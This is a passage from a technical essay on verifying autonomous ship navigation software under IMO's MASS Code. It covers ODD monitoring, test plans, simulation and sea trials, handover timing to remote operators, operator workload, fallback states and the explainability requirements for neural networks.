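Some limits are easy to measure. The ship can compare its position with a boundary on the chart, or the wind with the maximum in the design documents. The ODD also includes internal conditions, such as a failed component, so the system should check its own equipment. Each measurement needs a margin for error. If the minimum visibility is 2 nautical miles and the sensor can be wrong by 20%, the system should react when the sensor reads 2.4 nautical miles.

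Sensor performance is harder to measure, but AIS reports from other ships provide a check. If AIS reports a tanker 4 miles away and the camera doesn't detect it until it is 1 mile away, haze or a dirty lens has probably reduced the camera's range. This check works only when ships with AIS are nearby, and a camera that detects a tanker may still miss a kayak.

Designers can also have software compare each new image with those used in training and raise an alert if it looks too different. This could flag the first snowstorm of the winter. It is less useful when the image looks familiar, such as a calm, dark sea, but doesn't show the problem. If the software checks once a minute and is wrong once in a thousand checks, it would also raise about 1.4 false alarms per ship per day, and operators may soon stop taking it seriously.

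A different kind of monitor predicts whether the ship is about to break a rule. *Staying on Spec* (2026) applies temporal logic to encounters between an autonomous ship and one other vessel. The method uses traffic data to calculate a range of positions the other vessel could reach, rather than assuming a single future course. This can give an early warning when the prediction is uncertain, but the method monitors compliance with COLREG, not whether the ship is within its ODD. A ship in thick fog could be outside its ODD and still be complying with every rule towards the vessels it has detected.

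A system cannot monitor some of its own limits. If the operational design domain allows no more than five small boats within two miles, a system whose detector misses small boats will count too few and treat conditions as acceptable. The designer should replace such a limit with one that the ship can check independently, such as an area, a season or a time of day. Testers can then feed the system fog, glare, frozen images and wrong positions in a simulator, and record how long it takes to detect each one.

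### What the test plan should contain

The submitter has to set out all these tests in a verification and validation plan, which the flag state approves with the preliminary design. According to paragraph 2.7 of annex 1, the plan should describe how the submitter will verify the autonomous and remotely operated functions, and should consider:

- functions and components that the risk assessment rates as high risk;
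- boundary conditions and the system's safety requirements and constraints;
- cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components;
- incorrect or unexpected inputs, input sequences and timing;
- the system's reaction to faults and failures;
- fail-safe modes and fallback states;
- operational procedures for the tests;
- ways to ensure that the tests themselves create no additional hazards.

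The plan should also contain a detailed timetable, and IMO suggests that the flag state and any independent verifier review progress periodically. The submitter should send in each test procedure before the test, and afterwards a report that links the results to the plan and the design documents.

The list is a good basis for testing collision avoidance. "Boundary conditions" could cover the angle at which an overtaking becomes a crossing, and "unexpected inputs" could cover an AIS message that places a ship on land. But the paragraph sets no minimum number of encounters, no acceptable rate of violations and no separate requirement for small craft. The flag state and the submitter have to agree on these, preferably before the first results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose limits the software has already met.

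### Testing again after an update

A maker might update the software a year after approval so that the ship keeps further away from ferries. In a crossing where the ship turned 20° in the original tests, it might now turn 40°, towards a third vessel that was not a problem before. The original result would no longer be evidence of how the software handles this encounter.

Under the Code, an additional survey should follow major modifications, which may include updates that could affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. The submitter should also re-evaluate the ConOps after any software change and, if the ConOps changes, repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment. The update for ferries changes how the ship behaves in traffic, but it might be compatible, secure and stable, and leave the ConOps unchanged. Whether it counts as major would then be open to interpretation.

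Basing the amount of re-testing on changes in behaviour would be safer. The maker could rerun every stored encounter with the new version and examine those in which the ship acts differently. It should also repeat the search for failures, because the hardest encounters for the old version may not be the hardest for the new one. An update to the detector also requires new perception tests, including tests on boats that the old version detected easily. Müller and colleagues found that training that improved compliance also made the ship less likely to arrive, which is a reason to compare all the scores.

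### Simulation or sea trials?

Software updates are one of the strongest arguments for simulation, because nobody can repeat a full programme of sea trials every few months. At sea, ten thousand encounters of 20 minutes each would take 139 days without a break. Simulators can run many encounters at once, repeat them exactly, and include collisions that would be too dangerous to stage. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* argues that real-life testing will not be enough for such complex systems. DNV has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it runs its own simulation platform, but the time needed for sea trials supports it.

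Simulators, however, contain only what their designers put into them. In the tests by Pedersen and colleagues, the other ships sailed straight on, and in those by Müller and colleagues, the other vessel obeyed the rules. Real officers hesitate, call each other on the radio, and sometimes turn the wrong way. Rain, spray and reflections are also difficult to simulate well enough to test a camera. If the simulator and the navigation system are built on the same wrong assumption, the tests won't reveal it, however many the system passes.

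Sea trials use the real ship and sensors in real waters, but include only a few encounters with other vessels. Trial crews usually agree on the manoeuvres beforehand and keep a safe distance, so the trials may leave out the situations in which the software is most likely to fail. Trials held in good summer weather also give a flag state little evidence of how the software will perform at night or in bad weather.

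Engineers can also test scale models. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a facility where researchers can run the same software in a simulator and on a model ship in a basin. One group used the model to test automatic docking. Basin tests add real water and motion to what a simulator offers, but not the traffic or weather of a shipping lane.

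IMO recommends model tests or simulations before the full-scale test, but states in paragraph 3.5 of annex 1 that simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". This is the right rule for a technology that people have so little experience with, provided nobody expects a handful of trials to find rare failures. Full-scale trials are mainly useful for checking the simulator. In the crossing, the formulas predict a distance of 1.46 nautical miles after a 30° turn. If the real ship passes at 1.2 miles because it takes time to turn, the tester should correct the simulator and run the affected encounters again.

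A submitter could therefore simulate most of the encounters and choose the trials to test the simulator. Some trials should repeat encounters that the software only just passed, with enough distance added to keep them safe. Others should use real small boats, at night and in poor weather, to measure how far away the ship detects them. If the measured distances differ from those in the simulator, the simulated results for small boats are unreliable, however many there are.

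## Handing a task back to a person

Tests can show when a navigation system becomes unreliable, and most designs rely on a person to take over at that point. IMO expects crew and remote operators to "always be able and prepared to take over" and, under paragraph 8.7.2 of the Code, to do so "without risk to the outcome of the task". Under paragraph 8.7.4, they should have ample time and enough information to establish situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

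Operators should also be able to interpret the system's output, check its decisions and override it (paragraph 8.7.1). Software designers should give operators the means to take control in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption (paragraph 10.7). None of these paragraphs gives a specific time.

Saying that an operator can always take over is a strong claim about human performance, and evidence can contradict it. Whether she can take over depends on how early the software alerts her, how quickly she responds and what else she is doing at the time. A submitter who writes "operator takes over" in a task allocation summary is predicting all three.

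### Six steps and a deadline

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a "handover", in which the automation detects a critical event and passes control to the operator, from a "takeover", in which the operator detects the event herself. The operator has to complete most of the same steps in both cases.

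| Step | What has to happen | What can delay or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software recognises that it needs help and says so | It has not noticed its own failure |
| Attention | The operator notices and leaves her other work | Another ship needs her, or she has just dealt with several false alarms |
| Connection | The ship's data and controls reach her | The link is slow, or another station still has control |
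| Understanding | She works out what the ship and the traffic are doing | She has too little information, or too much |
| Decision | She chooses an action | Several vessels are close and the rules conflict |
| Manoeuvre | The ship receives the command and turns or slows | The ship is heavy and responds slowly |

If the operator has to notice the problem herself, there is no alert step and nothing limits how long she may take. In the earlier example of the unlit wooden boat, she might never notice.

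The Code's chapter on remote operations deals mainly with the connection. Operators should know the state of the link, which systems they can control and which station has control. Only one station should have control at a time, and the ship should never be without control during a transfer. Designers have to reconcile these rules with the provision that people can override a navigation system immediately. If one station had to release control before another could take it, a frozen computer could block the override. The second station therefore needs a way to take control even if the first hasn't released it.

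A head-on meeting shows how much time the steps can take. The invented coastal ship and another vessel approach each other at 12 knots each, so the distance between them shrinks by 24 nautical miles an hour, or 0.4 miles a minute. From 6 miles apart, they would collide in 15 minutes. If avoiding action has to start at 2 miles, the time available for the first five steps is:

time available = (distance at the alert − 2 miles) ÷ 0.4 miles per minute

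An alert at 6 miles leaves 10 minutes, and one at 3 miles leaves 2.5 minutes. Against a container ship doing 20 knots, the same alerts leave 7.5 and 1.9 minutes. If the operator's response time is known, the formula also gives the latest point at which the software can call them.

| Operator's time from alert to decision | Latest distance for the alert (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2.1 |
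| 1 minute | 2.4 |
| 3 minutes | 3.2 |
| 5 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 minutes | 6.0 |

Some hazards appear too late for the software to reliably hand the task back to a person. If a ship travelling at 12 knots detects a drifting kayak half a mile ahead, it will reach the kayak in 2.5 minutes. If the ship needs the last quarter of a mile to get clear, the operator has 75 seconds to act. An attentive operator who already understands the situation might manage that, but a submitter can't assume that the operator always will. For such hazards, the software has to act by itself, or the ship has to slow down or stay away from places where kayaks are likely.

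### How long people take

Conventional ships provide some evidence on response times. When the officer on watch needs help, he calls the captain, who then has to take over a ship that has been running without him. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 master mariners about such calls. They said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

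In the head-on meeting, a captain who needs 2.9 minutes would be 24 seconds late if called at 3 miles. Some answers were much longer than the average, and the longest emergency time, 10 minutes, would use up all the time available after a call at 6 miles. A design that allows only for the average response time will fail whenever the person takes longer.

The captains also described their most stressful call. On average, they took 3.1 minutes to respond and estimated that they had 8.1 minutes to act. For their most recent call, the averages were 3.2 and 10.3 minutes, so they took about the same time to respond however urgent the call was. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to the bridge first and judge the urgency once there.

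These are recollections from a small sample, and only 37 of the captains answered every question. The times include getting to the bridge, which an operator already at her desk doesn't have to do. However, another officer can usually tell a captain what is happening, while an operator who takes over from software has to rely on automatic messages, at least at first. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 respondents found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's automatic messages and alarms, which 11 found ineffective.

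There is less evidence on operators who are already at their controls. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggests that takeovers are likely to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Twenty seconds is a reasonable lower estimate for a calm operator with one vessel, but too short for planning a real operations centre.

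Veitch and colleagues tested what makes a takeover harder. In their simulator, 32 navigators and gamers each completed a handover and then a takeover. They had watched the screens for 5 or 30 minutes beforehand, supervised one or three vessels, and had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with the critical event. Some had a decision support system. Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time to respond and without decision support. Neither group did better overall.

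The last result doesn't show that a centre could hire gamers instead of mariners. The test covered short interventions, while an operator on watch may also have to talk to a pilot, judge a storm or manage a fire. With only 32 participants, the test could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups. The finding that decision support helps is useful, but the support system also needs checking. If it uses the same data as the software that has just failed, it may give the operator bad advice when she most depends on it.

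Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed 100 studies on the transparency of automation to operators of autonomous ships and found that unsafe human control actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. A submitter should therefore test the handover itself, because separate tests of the software and the operator would not cover it.

In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, Lynch (2025) identified seven factors that affect decisions in such teams: decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, the division of tasks, accountability and situational awareness. She studied them through interviews, observation of teams and a technique that works through a task step by step to predict errors. In one case study, she compared how an uncrewed aircraft was supposed to land with what happened when it crashed while trying to land. An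 operations centre could do the same with its takeover drills. If the written procedure gives the operator one screen to check but recordings show the operator opening four, the time the ConOps allows for the takeover is probably too short.

### Boredom and loss of practice

A supervisor may have nothing to do for hours. The Code's only specific guidance on this is that watchkeeping duties should be designed to maintain attentiveness, and it doesn't explain how. Veitch and colleagues found that the length of passive monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly reassuring, but the half hour of monitoring in the experiment is only one-eighth of a four-hour watch, and people in an experiment expect something to happen, while an operator on her fortieth quiet night shift may not.

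Loss of skill takes months or years, so a short experiment cannot measure it. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, a 2021 concept paper by Porathe, draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when an operator who is out of practice has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than before.

Porathe's example is the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the automation suddenly passed control to pilots who struggled to understand their displays. All 228 people on board died. People usually have more time to respond on ships than on aircraft, but Porathe is warning about software that stops managing a situation just when it becomes confusing.

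The Code may make the loss of practice worse, because a flag state may accept experience in an operations centre as equivalent to sea service when an operator renews her certificate. She could then remain fully qualified for years without handling a ship herself. Training and drills can compensate for some of the lost practice, and the Code requires operators to take part in them where appropriate. A centre could also have operators steer by hand regularly in quiet waters, and send them to sea from time to time. Both measures would reduce the savings that made remote operation attractive.

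### How many ships can one person supervise?

Those savings depend largely on how many ships each operator supervises. MUNIN, an early European project on unmanned ships, planned for one operator to monitor up to six ships under relaxed conditions, according to Porathe, who worked on it. The project tested its shore centre in simulated scenarios with four master mariners and a ship engineer. Five people could identify gaps in the design, but they were too few to establish that one operator can safely monitor six ships. Man and Persson, who studied operations centres for electric ferries, also consider the possibility that operators will have to supervise several vessels at once.

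A simple model shows the effect of adding ships. Suppose that each ship needs its operator's full attention 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day, and that the ships need it independently of one another. With n ships, the chance that two or more need her at a given moment is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

This is the probability left over after subtracting the cases in which no ship or exactly one ship needs her.

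| | Three ships | Six ships |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more ships need the operator at once | 0.7% of the time | 3.3% of the time |
| She is already needed elsewhere when a particular ship needs her | 9.8% of cases | 22.6% of cases |

The 3.3% in the first row amounts to 287 hours a year. The second row is more useful for assessing the risk to one ship. With six ships, the operator already has another ship to deal with in almost a quarter of the cases when a particular ship needs her. A ConOps that assumes she can respond immediately would be wrong in those cases.

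However, ships rarely need attention independently of one another. Six vessels on the same coast may run into the same fog. Suppose each ship needs attention 32% of the time in bad weather and 2% otherwise, and the weather is bad 10% of the time. Each ship still needs attention 5% of the time on average, but two or more now need the operator at once 2.5% of the time with three ships and 6.7% with six. During bad weather, the figure for six ships is 62%.

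Shared software can be even worse, because a faulty update that makes all six navigation systems reject their radar data would make all six request an operator within seconds. Interference with satellite positioning could have the same effect. An owner can't work out how many operators the centre needs from average demand in quiet months, because it needs the most people on its worst days.

Operators are overloaded less often when they share ships. Two operators jointly responsible for six ships are overloaded only when three or more ships need attention at once, which happens 0.2% of the time in the independent case. If each had three ships of her own, at least one of them would be overloaded 1.4% of the time. With the shared weather, the figures rise to 2.9% for joint responsibility and 4.5% for separate ships, so sharing reduces overload by a much smaller proportion. Sharing also means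 that an operator may have to take over a ship she hasn't been watching, which lengthens the step of understanding.

The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre that operates several ships should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each, and a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks that covers all of them. Every flag state that issued one of the documents has to approve the plan. This should prevent a centre from counting the same operator in full for each of six ships, but each flag state still has to decide how many ships one operator may handle. Manning should be based on degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, so the bad-weather figures are the right ones to use.

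### Alerts that help and alerts that distract

An operator with several ships learns of most problems through alerts. Under chapter 13 of the Code, an alert should give her enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. If a generator failure shuts down a radar, a camera and a cooling pump, she should get one alert rather than four.

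A station that handles several ships should sort its alerts by ship and let the operator pass a ship's alerts to a colleague. Problems that affect more than one ship should count as alarms, the class of alert that calls for immediate attention. This helps with the faulty update, because six separate warnings might look like six minor faults. But passing alerts to a colleague doesn't help if every colleague is receiving them too.

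Dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship in an emergency and keep it until the emergency is over, which could take a long time. The crew of the *Charlotte Maersk* and outside helpers needed 24 hours to control the fire described earlier. An operator dealing with a fire like that cannot return to her other ships that night, so the centre needs someone else who can take them over.

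Early alerts give the operator more time, perhaps an hour before she has to act. The Code's examples include the loss of redundancy, such as the failure of one of two radars, and a critical system that is "about to exceed" its ODD. Alerting earlier also produces more false alarms. The image monitor in the previous section, with 1.4 false alarms per ship per day, would produce more than eight a day at a centre with six ships. Designers can reduce the burden by presenting early alerts silently and using sound only for alerts that need a response.

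### When nobody answers

A degraded ship is still within its operational envelope, so the operator has time to find out what is wrong and perhaps change the plan. Once the ship has left its envelope, the fallback response has to work even if she does nothing, because her absence may have triggered it.

IMO mentions several such reasons. If the link to shore fails or deteriorates, the response may include entering a fallback state. If an intruder compromises the operations centre, the ship should reject that centre's commands and either enter a fallback state or be controlled from elsewhere. If nobody answers a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. When nobody is on board, only the alarm at the control stations is useful.

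The Code has no equally specific rule for an operator who doesn't respond to a navigation alert, for instance because she has fainted or is busy with another ship. Chapter 13 relies on the existing principles for bridge alerts and doesn't set a time limit for an unmanned ship. The operational envelope includes the division of tasks between people and systems, so a submitter can close this gap by stating in the ConOps that the ship leaves its envelope if nobody accepts a handover within, say, two minutes. The ship would then have to enter a fallback state.

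Porathe proposes a countdown on the operator's screen, with a clear statement of what the software will do if the countdown reaches zero. The software would already be carrying out its preferred plan, and the operator could approve the plan or replace it. This would avoid a sudden handover like the one the pilots of flight 447 experienced. But he had not tested the idea with users, and it works only if the software has detected the problem and diagnosed it correctly. A countdown may also encourage a tired operator to let the software decide every time.

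Porathe suggests that the centre run an exact copy of the ship's software to cover short breaks in the link. As long as both copies have had the same information, the one ashore should predict what the ship is doing. The operator would see a simulation for a minute or two instead of a blank screen. The display should clearly mark it as a simulation, because it would not show, for example, a fishing boat that appeared after the link failed.

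Paragraph 9.6.2 also uses "fallback state" when performance is only reduced. The Code lists entry into a fallback state among the events that should trigger an alert. If a designer followed 9.6.2, the operator could get that alert every time a camera lost some of its range, and might stop treating it as urgent. The submitter should use the chapter 8 meaning throughout and describe the camera as degraded.

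### Stopping in a busy channel

A fallback state has to avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the environment, and the submitter should be able to test the response. The MUNIN project planned for a ship to stop if it lost contact with shore, but Porathe now considers this too simple. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 miles, the ship might as well continue for a while and wait for the link to return.

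An autonomous ship that stops to avoid an accident could cause one in a busy lane of the English Channel. A ship following one mile behind at 12 knots would reach it in five minutes. Porathe suggests that the autonomous ship should instead check for traffic, leave the lane, and then hold its position or anchor. Meanwhile, it should broadcast recorded radio messages and show the appropriate signals.

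This plan requires the ship to cross other vessels' paths, so it works only if the navigation system is still reliable. The right response depends on what has failed. The table below lists possible responses for the coastal ship in a busy lane.

| What has failed | What still works | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The link to shore | Detection and steering | Avoid traffic, leave the lane, then anchor or hold position |
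| Detection of other vessels | The link and steering | Warn other ships and slow down while the operator steers, if she has an independent view of the traffic |
| The link and detection | Steering and positioning | Warn other ships, hold a steady course at low speed for a short time, then anchor if the water is shallow enough |
| The engine | The link and detection | Signal that the ship can't manoeuvre, warn other ships, and anchor if possible |

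The response in the third row is poor. A steady course is at least predictable for other ships, but the ship may hit a boat it can't detect, and anchoring in a traffic lane obstructs the ships behind it. If the risk assessment shows that this combination is likely enough to matter, the owner should add an independent detection system or a second link, or avoid the channel. A fallback state should never result in an intolerable risk, so a submitter can't call a response "safe" just because nothing better is available.

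To support such planning, the Code calls for more than one independent fallback state if the risk assessment shows a need, and for machinery that tolerates the loss of the link. Someone ashore, or the ship itself, should be able to drop the anchor during a fallback state. The MASS Record lists the conditions for entering each fallback state, the response, and any set order in which the ship tries them. If all of them fail, the contingency plans may involve tugs or the coastguard, whose help will take much longer than two minutes.

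### Guaranteeing time to respond

Designers can make the operator's response time a requirement for both the centre and the ship, rather than assume that the operator will respond in time. The centre commits to answering every handover within a maximum time, R. The ship must be able to stay safe without help for at least that long, and it must call the operator before its guaranteed safe time drops below R. This replaces "ample time" with a number that the flag state can check.

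Suppose the centre commits to responding within five minutes, and the designers add a one-minute margin. In the head-on meeting, the ships close 2.4 miles in those six minutes, so the software must call the operator while the ships are still at least 4.4 miles apart. If it can't assess the situation reliably at that distance, either it must be able to avoid the other ship by itself or the centre must respond faster.

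Software can also give the operator more time. If the coastal ship slows to 6 knots when the two vessels are 4 miles apart, they take 6.7 minutes instead of 5 to close to 2 miles. *Foundation models on the bridge* argues for actions of this kind, which keep a ship safe between the alert and the override while the operator works out what is happening. Slowing down has its own risks, since it can make a ship harder to steer or confuse the vessel behind it.

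This approach gives the operator some freedom. If R is five minutes, she can fetch a coffee or help a colleague, as long as she can be back and ready to decide within that time. Under a vague duty to be "always prepared", she would have to watch a quiet screen for hours or break the rules. The centre can test whether it meets its commitment by running unannounced drills. By the same calculation as for accident-free years, about 300 drills without a late response would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are late. The drills should include night shifts and bad weather, and should measure the time taken to reach a sound decision rather than to press a button.

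The guarantee still depends on predicting what other vessels will do. If another ship suddenly turns towards the coastal ship, or a kayak appears at half a mile, the available time drops below R at once and the software has to handle the situation alone. It also gets no help from the operator if it fails without detecting the failure, because it never calls them.

The number of ships also affects R. Suppose an operator needs three minutes to take over a ship but has just started a four-minute task on another. Her response time is then seven minutes, and the software in the head-on meeting would have to call her at 4.8 miles, even without a margin. If she has two such tasks to finish first, the distance rises to 6.4 miles. An owner who wants to give her another ship should have to show that every ship she supervises can wait that long.

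## What the software must explain, and to whom

An operator who takes over a ship spends part of the available time working out what the software was doing and why. Paragraph 10.4 of the Code should make this easier, because it calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" throughout its service life and in every decision it makes. Paragraph 9.13 also calls for transparency in system design, but IMO doesn't define "transparent" or "explainable".

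A maker asked to explain its software could do so in three ways. The software can show what it has detected and what it intends to do, for example by drawing the planned turn on a chart. It can give the reason for a single decision, such as the COLREG rule it applied and the manoeuvres it rejected. Or the maker can document how its engineers built the software, including the training images, the test results and the known weaknesses. A list of training images would not help an operator who has a ferry on her starboard bow, and a line on a chart gives an assessor little evidence of how reliable the software is.

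The rest of paragraph 10.4 leans towards documentation. Its stated aim is for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods and data sources. Other paragraphs deal with displays. Under chapter 16, a navigation system should make its information and analysis accessible as necessary, and paragraph 10.7 calls for timely indicators of task status.

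Reasons for individual decisions get the least attention. Under the nearest provision, a display should present at least the cause of an audible alert on request. A ship that changes course without raising an alert could satisfy that provision without showing its operator the reason for the change. However, under paragraph 8.7.1 the operator should be able to verify the system's decisions, which is hard without knowing the reasons for them.

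### Who needs what

*Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Veitch and Alsos, 2021) divides the people who deal with an autonomous vessel into developers, primary users (operators and passengers) and secondary users (other vessels and bystanders). These groups don't include assessors or accident investigators, although the Code entitles both to information. The table adds them and omits passengers, whom the Code doesn't cover.

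| Audience | Question | What would answer it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did the software fail, and where else might it fail? | Sensor data, internal values, repeated runs | Days or weeks |
| Assessor | Is the evidence good enough for this use? | Design documents, data sources, test results with the failures included | Weeks or months |
| Operator | Should I intervene? | Detected objects, the plan, the reason and any doubts | Seconds or minutes |
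| Officer on another ship | What will it do next? | An early, obvious manoeuvre, plus lights, sound or radio | Seconds or minutes |
| Investigator | What happened, and why? | A complete record of inputs, decisions and commands | Months |

Developers can use explanations to decide what to test. If an analysis shows that a detector recognises small boats mainly by their white wakes, the detector will probably miss drifting boats. The developer can then collect images of drifting boats and measure how many it misses. The University of York's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance on assuring machine learning, lists this among the uses of interpretability, along with predicting a model's behaviour and understanding accidents.

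An assessor has to be harder to persuade, because a clear explanation of one successful manoeuvre can make software seem better than it is. The assessor needs the failed tests as much as the successful ones. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) examines the tester's role in building that trust.

Van de Merwe (2023), a researcher at DNV, describes transparency for operators as showing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The aim is to keep operators aware of the situation without overloading them. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues point out that remote supervision assumes people can perceive and understand the information about the ship. To learn what information supervisors need, van de Merwe's team drew on interviews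 with navigators, bridge observations and expert workshops.

### What an investigator can reconstruct

Under paragraph 9.10, logged data should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decision-making and remote operation where these apply. The data should be kept for at least 30 days and be available to investigators on request. There should also be ways to protect data on board during an accident and retrieve it afterwards. Every MASS should follow the SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the maritime equivalent of an aircraft's black box.

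Bryson (2019), in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, recommends such a recorder for robots like driverless cars. She argues that seeing exactly how a system works is not necessarily more useful than a log of its inputs and decisions. That is probably true for an investigator. If the log contains the original sensor data, the software version and its settings, the investigator can rerun the software, see whether it repeats the mistake, and change one thing at a time. If the software detects the boat once the investigator brightens the image, poor light was probably part of the cause.

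This works only if the ship keeps the original data. If the coastal ship runs down the unlit wooden boat, a log that lists only detected objects won't include the boat, so the investigator couldn't tell whether the camera missed it or the software classified it as a wave. Recording only when an alarm sounds has the same weakness. Storage costs are a poor reason to leave the images out, because four cameras recording at 8 megabits per second each would produce about 10 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on one large hard drive.

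Keeping data for 30 days is enough for a collision that everyone notices, but too short for rare faults. If software mishandles one encounter in 10,000 and a ship meets 20 vessels a day, the chance that the stored data include an example is 6% with 30 days of data and 52% with a year. Bryson, however, recommends that robots regularly overwrite old records because those records are likely to contain personal data. An owner could delete most images after 30 days but keep close passes and operator overrides for longer. The owner should also keep a random sample, because an undetected boat would not be logged as a close pass or prompt an override.

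### Signalling to other ships

An officer on another ship can't see the autonomous ship's displays, so he predicts its next move from its course, speed, lights and sound signals. A prompt 30° turn shows him that the ship is giving way. If the software spreads the same turn over six steps of 5°, the ship may save a little fuel and still pass at a safe distance, but the officer may not realise that it is giving way.

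When officers cannot tell from another ship's movements what it will do, they often call it on VHF radio. The design thesis *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* (Hodne and Skåden, 2022) reported that prototype autonomous ships of the time could not hold such conversations, and explored how they might. A remote operator can answer instead if the ship relays the call, but she may be busy with another ship.

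The ship could also broadcast its planned route electronically. This would help the trained crews of fishing boats and ferries, who, according to Veitch and Alsos, need clear information about what the autonomous ship is going to do. But crews on other vessels may act on the broadcast, so if the ship announces a starboard turn and then detects a kayak in the way, it has to correct the message at once.

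Kayakers and people in small leisure boats usually can't receive such broadcasts. Veitch and Alsos conclude that these people need confirmation that the ship has detected them. A permanent light that marks the ship as autonomous doesn't confirm this, and may make a kayaker feel safer than he is. A lamp aimed at each detected boat would be more useful, because a kayaker who saw no light would know to get out of the way. Kayakers would have to know what the lamp meant, and others must not mistake it for a navigation light, so governments would need to agree on a standard.

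### Trustworthy or explainable?

Some researchers doubt that explanation deserves so much attention. In 2019, Glomsrud and colleagues set trustworthiness against explainability in *Trustworthy versus Explainable AI in Autonomous Vessels*, published in the *Proceedings of the International Seminar on Safety and Security of Autonomous Vessels* (2020). Their position can be set out in four steps. The first two come from slides that a co-author presented for DNV GL (2019), and the last two follow the summary by Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*.

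1. People delegate responsibility to the people, institutions and technologies that they trust.
2. The conditions for trusting a technology resemble those for trusting people or institutions, so they are partly non-technical and include shared values.
3. Different users need different types of explanation.
4. Trustworthiness therefore depends on matching explanations to users' needs, and is a broader concept than explainable AI.

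Step 1 is doubtful as a description of shipping. An owner may delegate a task to save money, and an operator may supervise software because her employer tells her to. People can also trust a system that doesn't deserve it, so the argument must distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Schmitz (2025) gives Step 2 some support. In that study of autonomous maritime systems, operators judged trustworthiness by technical performance and by the credibility of the people behind the system. A maker that hides its failures could lose an operator's trust even if its software explains its course changes well.

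Step 3 is the strongest, and Veitch and Alsos agree with it. They also accept that users can work successfully with AI without knowing its inner workings. They still treat explanation as central because they think its purpose is a working relationship between people and the system. They see people as a source of resilience, and a machine can gain autonomy without people losing theirs. People can contribute only if they know the system's limits and when to intervene, so explanations should make both clear. One of their examples is milliAmpere2, an 8-metre passenger ferry built to cross a canal in Trondheim, whose instructions for passengers compare it to an elevator. Passengers can learn from this comparison how to use the ferry without learning how it avoids kayaks.

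Ranjan and colleagues present the two papers as opposed, but both propose tailoring the explanation to the user. The remaining dispute is over how far good performance can replace reasons. A captain trusts a compass without understanding magnetism because he can check it against known bearings. Flag states could treat collision avoidance software in much the same way if they had millions of realistic encounters to judge it by.

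An average success rate isn't enough for the operator. Suppose she supervises six ships that each make 20 avoidance manoeuvres a day, and 99% of the manoeuvres are sound. She can expect about one bad manoeuvre a day, but she can't tell from the average which of the 120 it is. She might be able to tell if the software gave a reason for each manoeuvre that she could check against the radar.

### Can a neural network meet paragraph 10.4?

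Systems that detect vessels in camera images usually rely on a neural network, a program with many adjustable values, often millions. In training, an algorithm adjusts these values until the network's output matches the labels on sample images. To process a new image, the network multiplies and adds numbers through many layers and produces a score for "ship". Engineers can print out every step, but a list of a million multiplications doesn't give anyone a reason for the score that they can check.

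Read strictly, paragraph 10.4 calls for an accurate and understandable reason for every decision. No established method reliably provides one for a large detection network. The Code lists analysis and decision-making as separate control actions, so its wording allows a submitter to argue that detection isn't a decision. But if the network misses a boat, the part of the software that makes decisions has no information about it. Paragraph 10.4 also applies to software at all stages of its operational life, whatever the software does.

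A network could meet several weaker readings of the requirement. One would require it to show its results, for example by drawing a box around each detected object on the live camera picture, with a confidence score. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, argues that safety-critical uses of AI need both the reasoning behind a decision and its degree of certainty. Testers can check whether about 80 of every 100 objects marked "80%" are in fact vessels. But the network draws no box around a boat it misses, so the operator also needs to see the picture itself.

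Under another reading, an approximate reason would be enough, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Testers can check the map by covering the highlighted part and seeing whether the score drops. Heat maps could help a developer discover the reliance on wakes, but an operator with a minute to decide would learn more by looking at the boat.

The paragraph is easiest to satisfy if it is read as requiring the maker to document the training data, the methods, the test results for each type of vessel and the known weaknesses. This reading fits the paragraph's stated aim, and a network can meet it in full. However, documentation alone gives the operator nothing to use during an encounter.

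A sensible design would combine documentation with displayed results and leave the choice of manoeuvre to a conventional program that applies written rules. That program can give an exact reason for each turn, provided the detections are right. If a network also chooses the manoeuvre, as in software trained by reinforcement learning, much more remains unexplained. However, Osaka Metropolitan University has announced a collision-avoidance AI, developed with ClassNK, that explains its intentions and the basis for its judgments. Since the readings differ, the flag state and the submitter should record in the evaluation criteria which one they are using.

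### Do explanations improve decisions?

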